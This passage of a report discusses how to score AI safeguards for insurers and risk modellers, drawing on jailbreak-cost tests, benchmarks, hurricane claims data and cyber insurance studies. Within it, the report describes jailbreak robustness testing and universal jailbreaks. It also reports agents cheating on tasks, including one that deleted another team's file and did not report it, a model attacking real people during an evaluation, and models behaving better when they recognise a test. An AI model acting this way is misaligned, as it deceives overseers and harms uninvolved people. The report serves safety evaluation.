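| | Cyber | $581, moderate | $6,200, strong |

When the attacker skips the screen, all eight costs below the test's upper limit rise by one band. Gemini's cyber safeguards, for example, become "strong" although Gemini itself hasn't changed. The bands that assume screening are better for a risk model, because a sensible attacker would screen, but anyone who uses the bands should state which assumption they rest on.

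Averages are even less reliable. In biology, Grok and Gemini each have only a lower bound on cost, $14,200. Treating that bound as the actual cost gives five-domain averages of about $2,960 for Grok and $3,160 for Gemini. The high biology figure puts both averages in the moderate band, although Grok is weak in four domains and Gemini in three. The median avoids this problem here but can also hide weak domains, since a model with three strong domains and two weak ones would have a strong median.

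Which of Grok's domains is weakest depends on how cost is calculated. Cyber has the lowest average cost per jailbreak, but chemical has the lowest expected cost of a first confirmed jailbreak. On that second measure, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains that FAR.AI broke. A provider with money to fix only one domain would choose differently depending on which measure it used.

The strong band covers everything from $5,000 up, but FAR.AI's test measures only up to $14,200, so it can't rank Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit rises in proportion to the number of jailbreaks tested. If FAR.AI tried 10,000 random variants instead of 1,000 and still found nothing, the limit would be about $142,000, but the test would cost roughly ten times as much. Attacks that adapt to the model's answers are probably a better use of the money, since fixed attacks gain little against the strongest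 models.

FAR.AI's other proposal, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, is pass-or-fail. A model passes if no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The set consists of the 67 building blocks from FAR.AI's test and their combinations. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that other leading developers already use and have described publicly, so a developer whose model fails can't claim that the problem is unsolved. Of the four models, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the July test.

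Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard proves a model is below the state of the art, but that passing doesn't prove it secure. The standard sets a minimum and doesn't rank the models that meet it. It leaves out adaptive attacks, and FAR.AI plans to revise it as attacks and defences develop, so a model could pass Version 1.0 and fail the next version without changing. Anyone citing a pass should give the version. A developer could also train a model on these attacks and pass without making it much safer against others, a common problem with public tests. FAR.AI withholds the details of successful jailbreaks, which reduces the problem but can't remove it when most of the building blocks come from public sources.

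### A rating schedule for insurers

Trout and colleagues want insurance advisory bodies such as ISO to develop a rating schedule for AI agents, modelled on the fire schedule. An agent's composite score would reflect how current its guardrails are, how robust its monitoring is, how it performed in stress tests, and how well the organisation's governance follows best practice. They do not propose weights for these factors.

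The weights would matter a great deal, because a composite score lets good documentation make up for a poor stress test result. Suppose each of the four parts is worth 25 points. One firm gets full marks for guardrails, monitoring and governance but only five points for the stress test, for a total of 80. Another gets 15 points for each of the first three parts and 25 for the stress test, for a total of 70. The first firm scores higher even though its agent fails when somebody attacks it. A minimum mark for the stress test would prevent this, much as the six-sided safe rating requires every side to hold.

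The report also gives a schematic formula for the price of a policy:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is how much the customer uses AI, and the accumulation loading covers the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. Safeguards enter mainly through the system factor, which adjusts the price for features associated with lower risk, even when the exact reduction is unknown. Trout and colleagues point to discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance for excellent security, and to price differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance based on engineers' safety reports. They want insurers to give more weight to a safeguard's quality than to its presence. A defence against prompt injection that separates an agent's instructions from the data it reads should earn a larger discount than a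 filter that a creative attacker can bypass.

The formula makes it easy to count a safeguard twice. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating probability from tests of the customer's actual system, and those tests already include the effect of any filter that was on. In an invented example, an insurer tests an agent with its filter on and expects 0.02 incidents per million requests, instead of 0.025 without the filter. At $100,000 per incident and ten million requests a year, the expected loss is $20,000. With a sector factor of 1.2, a loading of 1.1 and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $29,333. If the insurer then applies a system factor of 0.8 for the filter, the premium drops to $23,467, which is a fifth too low. The system factor should cover only what the test couldn't measure, such as a plan for responding to incidents.

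This schedule would describe a policyholder's own system, whereas FAR.AI's bands describe a provider's model. A retailer's agent could score well on the insurer's schedule while running on a model in FAR.AI's weak band, if the retailer's own limits prevent the losses the policy covers.

### What Gray Swan's tracker scores

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker went public on December 1, 2026, and attracted attention for its reward-hacking score. The score measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, not how well safeguards prevent misuse. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large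 file that another team was using, and didn't report it. Cheating rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In this test, the user wants honest work and the agent fails to do it. Nobody is attacking the agent, so a cheating rate belongs in a risk model of accidents and misconduct, where it affects how often things go wrong. In a risk model of deliberate misuse, it can't replace a measure of how hard the agent is to jailbreak. The reason to care about the rate, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), is that small-scale cheating suggests worse behaviour when more is at stake. That prediction is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

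Two other benchmarks among the tracker's 17 score safeguards, as the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan's front page shows chemical, biological and cheating scores for three models, and GPT-6.2 Astra does best on all three, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and then Gemini 4 Neon. Neon's rate is about twice Astra's for biological weapons, four times for chemical weapons and ten times for cheating. Three models are too few to show that the order usually agrees. Even if it does, an insurer who used the cheating rate as a stand-in for biological safeguards would overstate the ratio of Neon's rate to Astra's about fivefold.

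### A sample scorecard

A useful scorecard would report each measurement separately. The one below describes a fictional model, and all its numbers are invented. The tests ended on December 1, 2026. For each domain, testers sent 1,200 plain harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones on similar subjects. Four experts then had 40 hours each to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on 75% of the domain's requests. They used public tools and ordinary accounts on which the provider had suspended bans. After the provider restored bans, a separate team planted 50 complete harmful projects in its traffic. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

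| Entry | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered | 0.2% (0.02–0.6%) | 1% (0.5–1.7%) | 5% (3.8–6.4%) | Next model version |
| Harmless requests refused | 8% (6.5–9.7%) | 4% (3.0–5.3%) | 2% (1.3–3.0%) | Next model version |
| Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak | over 53 | 9 (4–33) | 2 (0.9–7) | March 1, 2027 |
| Planted projects stopped in time | 92% (81–98%) | 80% (66–90%) | 30% (18–45%) | March 1, 2027 |

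In the cyber column, the card's first row shows that the model refuses 95% of plain harmful requests. The other rows show two problems that the refusal rate doesn't measure: an expert needs only two hours to get past the safeguards, and the provider stops fewer than a third of the harmful projects.

The intervals for hours are wide even with four testers, and they assume that every hour of searching has the same chance of success. If a rival model took 15 hours in the chemical domain, its interval would be about 7 to 55 hours, which overlaps too much with this model's interval to justify ranking the two. The biological entry is a censored estimate, based on 160 expert hours without success.

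The card would also need to list how long a novice takes to use a published jailbreak and how quickly the provider has blocked such jailbreaks in the past. The novice's time would go out of date fastest, because it depends on which jailbreaks are circulating when it is measured.

Trout and colleagues recommend repeating technical tests about every quarter and auditing all the controls once a year. The March dates follow the quarterly interval. An entry should expire early after a new model version, a change in the classifiers' settings, or a published universal jailbreak that works on the model.

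Once an entry has expired, a modeller has to decide what to assume about the safeguards. Hurricane modellers treat missing details as average. If AI modellers did the same, a provider whose safeguards had become worse than average could gain by skipping the retest. Giving an expired entry no credit would be safer, because the provider would then have a reason to test on time.

### One headline grade

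A scorecard with a dozen numbers is hard to use for a yes-or-no decision. An official choosing software for a government department has no way to weigh nine expert hours in chemistry against a 30% detection rate in cyber. FAR.AI suggests governments could make its Minimal Standard a condition of public purchasing, which works only because a model either meets it or doesn't. ISO similarly reduces 1,243 data points to a class so that participating insurers can apply the resulting credit automatically. A single public grade also embarrasses weak providers more than a table of confidence intervals does.

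However, a single grade cannot serve users who need different weights. A hospital worried about ransomware cares about the cyber column, while a biosecurity agency cares about the biological one. A grade also discards information needed to model losses. Two models can both get MLCommons' grade of Good even though one gives harmful answers almost three times as often as the other. Grades also give providers a reason to work on whatever will move them up to the next grade, even if a different fix would prevent more harm.

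Defenders of a single grade can answer the first objection by grading each model on its weakest domain. Users would then know that the model's safeguards are at least that strong in every domain. But developers would get no credit for improving any domain but the weakest. Grok's progress in biology between versions 4.3 and 4.5 may be the most valuable improvement in FAR.AI's dataset, yet Grok's overall grade would have stayed at weak because of chemistry.

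A separate grade for each domain would fix this and add little complexity. ISO already does something similar, with one class for houses and another for commercial buildings, and insurers seem to manage with two. People who need a single overall grade could still use the weakest domain's. The other objections apply to domain grades as well, because a band is too coarse for a loss calculation however many bands there are. An insurer pricing a policy against cyberattacks should use the entries in the cyber column instead of the grades.

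## Checking that a score predicts loss

A safeguard score should be used in a loss calculation only if systems that score better later have smaller losses. None of the AI scores described so far has passed that test. Property insurers can sometimes run this test on buildings, because a hurricane damages thousands of houses in one night and the insurers have a record of each one.

### Hurricane Sally

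Fortified is a voluntary building standard from the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), an insurer-funded research body. Its Roof level requires stronger fasteners and a sealed roof deck. Its Gold level adds protected doors and windows and strong, continuous connections from roof to foundation. Laboratory tests and catastrophe models had predicted that Fortified construction would cut wind losses by 20–50%. Hurricane Sally, which hit Alabama as a Category 2 storm in September 2020, was the first hurricane to strike many Fortified houses.

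Alabama's insurance regulator ordered insurers to report on every house they covered for hurricane wind south of Interstate 10. It also commissioned a study of the results, *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (Alabama Department of Insurance and Center for Risk and Insurance Research, 2025). Eighty-six insurers replied. After removing mobile homes and other unsuitable cases, the researchers had 40,195 policies, covering 25,093 conventional houses, 7,417 Fortified houses (1,705 Roof and 5,712 Gold), and 7,685 houses that owners had built or re-roofed under local codes with the same requirements as Fortified.

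The researchers compared Fortified with conventional houses in three ways. They first compared simple averages. They then dropped claims for fallen trees, which caused 46% of all claims and which the standard isn't designed to prevent. Finally, they compared each Fortified house with the nearest conventional house within a quarter of a mile, so that both had faced much the same weather. Fortified houses had 55–74% fewer claims according to the researchers' summary, but 56–76% fewer according to their tables. The average claim on a Fortified house, as a share of the house's value, was 15–40% smaller.

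The third comparison matters because Gold houses stood closer to the sea. After the researchers removed the tree claims, Gold appeared to cut claims by 63%, less than Roof's 69%. When they compared Gold houses with near neighbours, the reduction rose to 76%. A comparison of AI models could mislead in the same way, since the best-defended models may also be the most capable and attract the most attackers.

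The researchers repeated the neighbour comparison for the houses under equivalent local codes, which they call Code Roof and Code Gold:

| Type of house | Houses compared | Reduction in claim frequency | Insured loss per house | Neighbours' loss per house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Roof | 1,558 | 73% | $791 | $3,341 |
| Code Roof | 6,411 | 34% | $3,018 | $3,750 |
| Fortified Gold | 5,150 | 76% | $938 | $4,897 |
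| Code Gold | 460 | 66% | $745 | $3,643 |

Insured losses were 76% lower for Fortified Roof homes and 81% lower for Fortified Gold homes than for their neighbours, which were larger reductions than the models had predicted. But one storm can't confirm the whole vulnerability curve, and the researchers expect the gap between Gold and Roof to widen in winds stronger than Sally's.

Code Roof and Fortified Roof had the same requirements, but Fortified Roof houses suffered less than half the damage. The main known difference is who checked the work. Local officials inspected the Code Roof houses on an ordinary schedule, which may not let them see every detail. For a Fortified designation, a trained evaluator has to verify every requirement, and IBHS then checks the evaluator's information.

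### Could careful owners explain the gap?

Owners who choose to seek a Fortified designation may look after their houses better, and their houses may be newer. The researchers matched houses by location but not by age. The first Fortified houses were built only about a decade before the storm, so some of the 73% reduction probably comes from comparing new roofs with old ones. Roof age explains less of the gap between Fortified Roof and Code Roof, because every Code Roof house also had a fairly recent roof.

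Deductibles don't seem to explain it either. Owners with high deductibles file fewer claims, but Fortified Roof owners who filed claims had an average deductible of about $6,900, lower than the $7,500 for owners of conventional houses.

The matched houses may still differ in hidden ways, such as neglect. About 11.9% of the Code Roof houses had a claim, roughly 2.5 times the 4.8% among the matched Fortified Roof houses. To explain the whole gap, neglect would have to make a claim at least 2.5 times as likely and be at least 2.5 times as common among the Code Roof houses. Both are possible, but the effect of neglect would have to be very strong. A weaker effect could still explain part of the gap.

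Code Gold houses, however, did about as well as Fortified Gold ones, and the researchers don't know why. Inspectors may find it easier to check a house under construction than a replacement roof, and the local codes required Gold only for new houses. But owner selection would also produce a gap mainly at the Roof level, because the owner usually decides how to replace a roof, while a builder often decides how to build a new house. The Code Gold sample is also small, with only 33 to 217 houses in each band of wind speed (slides from the University of Alabama Center for Risk and Insurance Research, 2025).

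The researchers think independent evaluation is the likely cause of the difference at the Roof level, but they say they can't test this. IBHS, which runs the Fortified programme, gave them technical support. Inspection probably explains a good part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it.

The result is still a reason not to give an unverified safeguard full credit. An insurer who assumed that Code Roof houses would do as well as Fortified Roof ones, relative to their neighbours, would have expected to pay about $890 per house, but the actual figure was $3,018. AI companies often describe safeguards that no outsider has checked, and a safeguard may not cover every user, as with Anthropic's contractors. A modeller should therefore record who verified each safeguard and whether they checked it on every route into the model. Until there are loss data for AI, modellers will have to use their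 judgement to set the penalty for an unverified safeguard, and they should not base it on the Alabama ratio.

### Security controls and cyber insurance claims

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison to AI because the losses come from people who choose their targets. The broker Marsh McLennan has compared its clients' security with their later claims, measuring security first by observing the firms from outside and then by asking them about their controls.

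Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* tests the ratings sold by Bitsight, a company that scores firms' security from what is visible on the internet. The analysts took each firm's rating at the start of a year and counted the malicious attacks it reported to insurers that year. They covered 12,000 firms and almost 16,000 company-years between 2018 and 2021. The incident rate was 2.35%, or about 375 incidents.

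Firms in the lowest band, with ratings of 300–500, were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as firms rated above 750. The ratio was 3.2 for ratings of 500–650, 1.5 for 650–700 and 1.1 for 700–750. The rating therefore identified badly run firms much better than it distinguished good firms from very good ones. An AI score might have the same limitation, in which case differences between high scores would justify very little difference in price.

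Four components of the overall rating, including how quickly a firm fixes known software flaws, tracked incidents in the study more closely than the rating itself did. Bitsight had given these components small weights, and it planned to revise the rating because of the results. Nobody can correct the weights in an AI composite score this way until there are losses to compare the score with.

The comparison between bands doesn't adjust for firm size or industry, which could account for some of the difference. Large firms have more devices for Bitsight to find flaws in and for criminals to attack. The study also counts incidents without measuring their cost.

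For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, analysts matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. They divided the incident rate among firms without a control by the rate among firms with it:

| Control | Ratio | Firms with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 96% |
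| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The ratio of 5.58 may be imprecise because 96% of firms already had the control. If 1,000 firms had answered and 2.35% had an incident, as in the Bitsight study, only 40 firms would have lacked the control, and the ratio would depend on about four incidents among them. Marsh McLennan lists the ratios without confidence intervals.

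In the two rows on fixing flaws, quick repair of critical flaws went with a smaller benefit than quick repair of high-severity ones, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. Perhaps only the best-run firms fix the less urgent flaws within a week, so the answer reflects the quality of the security department more than the effect of the repairs. The analysts considered each control separately and warn against multiplying the ratios. Multiplying just the three highest would imply that a firm with none of those controls was 36 times as likely to have an incident as a firm with all three.

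Multifactor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code, helped only when firms used it everywhere. Firms that required it for remote access, administrators and their most sensitive data were 1.44 times less likely to have an incident. For firms that required it only for administrators, the same ratio was 0.85, which Marsh McLennan treats as no effect. Monitoring also helps less when its coverage has gaps. However, the firms reported their own controls, and some may have overstated them.

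Later results can be much more modest. In its 2025 update, *Cybersecurity signals*, Marsh McLennan found that firms that rehearse their breach response were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Even this difference may partly reflect the kind of firm that holds rehearsals, rather than the effect of rehearsing.

### Scores that go out of date

Alabama insurers must give a Fortified Roof house a 35% discount on the wind part of its premium, but only 20% once the roof is more than five years old, to allow for ageing. An AI safeguard can lose far more of its strength in a day if someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

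The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so loss data come from systems that customers have largely stopped using. Trout and colleagues therefore expect that the usual practice of collecting claims for several years and then setting a price will not work for AI. An AI insurer would learn very little about current products from a study as slow as Alabama's, which appeared almost five years after the storm.

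A short expiry date only partly prevents scores from becoming outdated. If universal jailbreaks appeared at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one appearing would be 78% within 90 days of a test and 39% within 30 days. Even with monthly testing, many scores would be wrong by the time they expired.

The provider's repair time should therefore be part of the score. Suppose a safeguard has a modifier of 0.2 while it works and 1 while a jailbreak is circulating, and that attacks are quick enough for the modifier to change at once. If the safeguard works for 60 days on average and each repair takes 10, the average modifier is 0.31. If each repair takes 30 days, the average is 0.47, more than twice what a tester would measure while the safeguard was working.

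The clearest sign of decay is a different result when testers rerun an old attack set on a supposedly unchanged product. They can easily rerun a small fixed set every week and order a full retest if the result changes. A fixed set won't reveal new attacks, but a standing bounty can, because it pays outsiders to report them. A month without reports is informative only if people were looking for jailbreaks, so the provider should publish how many people took part and how many hours they spent, along with the number of jailbreaks they found.

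### Attackers who switch models

A person refused by one AI model can try another, whereas wind doesn't move to the house next door when a roof holds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes three possible outcomes and considers which happens first: the attacker gives up, attracts the attention of security staff, or finds a weak enough model.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two equally capable models, A and B, each start with 100 attackers. A's safeguards let 20% through and B's let 80% through. Three-quarters of the attackers stopped by one model then try the other once.

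| Share let through by A | Share let through by B | Attackers who get help |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 184 |
| 20% | 80% | 151 |
| 10% | 80% | 145.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 93 |

Cutting the share that A lets through from 20% to 10% reduces the total by under 4%, while halving B's share reduces it by 38%. A's developer could therefore truthfully report that its safeguards had become twice as strong, even though the public was hardly any safer.

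Switching also distorts checks of scores against incidents. A's stronger safeguards prevent 18% of the harm, since the total is 151 in the second row and 184 in the first, where A is as weak as B. But comparing A with B in the second row, where 23 attackers get help from A and 128 from B, would suggest that A's safeguards prevent 82%. This estimate is too high because most of the incidents missing from A have moved to B.

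Open-weight models make the problem worse. If B were an equally capable open-weight model whose safeguards stopped no one, even perfect safeguards on A would only cut the total from 180 to 175. When an open model catches up with a closed one, the closed model's score can stay the same while the loss its safeguards prevent falls to almost nothing. A closed model's score should therefore be reported with a list of the dangerous tasks that the best open models can already do.

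No single provider can see whether its attackers have moved to another provider. The evidence would be a fall in misuse at one provider with no fall in the total, or a rise at its rivals soon after it tightened its safeguards. Finding it requires incident reports from several providers and from victims, with the model named wherever investigators can identify it. Anthropic had to disable Claude Fable 5 abruptly in June 2026, which may have created a natural experiment. Other providers could check whether their own misuse alerts rose in the days that followed.

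### Failures that happen all at once

A jailbreak that works on a provider's model may work on thousands of its customers' products, and most deployments rely on three providers. Safeguard failures may therefore be less independent than building defects such as a badly nailed roof, which doesn't weaken the roofs on the next street.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 rely on one safeguard that fails completely once a century, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years and $1 billion in the other, which still averages $10 million a year.

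This makes a good claims record much less reassuring. With the shared safeguard, the insurer has a 95% chance of seeing no claims in its first five years. That record would be only five years of evidence about one safeguard, but the insurer might mistake it for 5,000 policy-years of evidence that the score was right.

Similar incidents at unrelated customers of the same provider are a warning sign of a shared weakness. Testers can look for this weakness before any loss occurs by trying a jailbreak that works on one deployment, unchanged, on a sample of others. A bounty could pay extra for jailbreaks that transfer in this way. After an incident, insurers should group claims by cause, so that 300 claims from one jailbreak count as a single failure when they check the score. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider for now, because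 they can't yet insure that risk. If an insurer follows this advice, a score could predict its claims well because the policy excludes the events in which the score fails.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a house, an AI model can sometimes tell a test from a real event, and it may behave differently as a result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure comes from tests of the model's own conduct, not of its resistance to jailbreaks.

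A tester who kept only the runs without suspicion would have very little evidence. If suspicion arose in 96% of runs, only 40 of 1,000 would remain. If the model behaved well in all 1,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour would be 0.3%. With only the 40, the limit would be 7.2%. Those 40 might also be unrepresentative, because scenarios that offer little chance to misbehave probably arouse the least suspicion.

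How much a model's recognition of a test changes its behaviour is a separate question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. They judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post fairly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

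One experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. A risk model that used the 7% figure would understate Fable 5.2's cheating without the added line almost fivefold. The results come from one unusual environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

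Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. During a cyber evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran simulated versions of the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that believes its situation is simulated may therefore look worse in a test than it would in use, or may mistake a real situation for a test and do harm. A modeller can't correct for test recognition by always adjusting the score in the same direction.

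The sign to look for is a difference between matched runs with and without cues that they are a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can. Both matter, because a model that never mentions a test may still be able to spot one.

The best remedy is blind inspection, in which inspectors would open ordinary accounts, pay as customers do, copy the wording and pace of real traffic, and choose dates that the provider's staff don't know. This also prevents the provider from tightening its settings for the test. A few senior people at the company would still have to know, so that nobody reports the inspectors to the police. Inspectors can't make every scenario convincing, least of all one involving a catastrophe, so they should also compare the rate of misconduct in tests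 with the rate in monitored everyday use.

### Data for a statistical check

Alabama's order to insurers is a good model for collecting AI loss data. Insurers had to report 29 items in a standard format for every insured house, entering a zero where there was no claim. Without those zeros, the researchers could have counted damaged Fortified houses but not worked out how often Fortified houses escaped damage.

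| Alabama data on each house | Equivalent for each AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Year of construction and of the last new roof | Model version and date of the last change to its safeguards |
| Building code or Fortified level | Score in each domain at the start of the period, and who verified it |
| Location, which the researchers matched to wind and rain | Number and skill of the attackers who tried |
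| Replacement cost and insurance limits | Volume of use and the most the deployment could lose |
| Amount paid, including zeros | Losses to the customer and to others, including zeros |
| Whether a tree caused the damage | Whether the harm came by a route that the safeguard was meant to block |

The third row would be the hardest to fill. Alabama's wind speeds came from a reinsurer's research unit, independently of the claims. An AI provider mostly learns about attackers from its own monitor, so a provider with a poor monitor would appear to have few attackers. An outside body could reduce this problem by running the same detector over a sample of every provider's traffic.

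The Alabama researchers regretted not asking for the date of each claim, the cost of handling it and the nature of the damage. For AI, the time of each incident is essential because the safeguard may have changed that week. Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database for insurers, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, and a voluntary anonymous scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation. They also suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Those reports could show what caused each incident, but the database would also need to include deployments that had no incidents.

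A study could feasibly include enough deployments to test whether a score predicts loss, at least for ordinary losses. If 2% of weakly protected deployments and 1% of well-protected ones had an incident each year, the study would need to follow about 2,300 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that incidents are independent. If incidents at any two customers of the same provider had a correlation of even 0.01, one provider's customers could never provide more information in a year than 100 independent deployments, however many signed up, and three providers' customers could provide no more than 300 would.

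The shared risk matters much less in a comparison between customers of the same provider. If two retailers use the same model and only one caps refunds at $200, a jailbreak of that model exposes both. A few thousand policies could therefore show whether a policyholder's own controls reduce its losses. Showing the same for the provider's safeguards would take many years of data or many more providers. A provider could get an answer sooner by introducing a new classifier to a random half of its accounts first, though attackers who moved between the halves would make the effect harder to measure.

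Testing statistically whether a score predicts deaths from an engineered pathogen would require an unacceptable number of deaths, but modellers can still check earlier steps in the calculation. Providers could compare how long attackers they banned took to get their first harmful answer with how long testers took. They could also record in advance what share of planted projects they expect to stop, and have blinded inspectors check the actual share.
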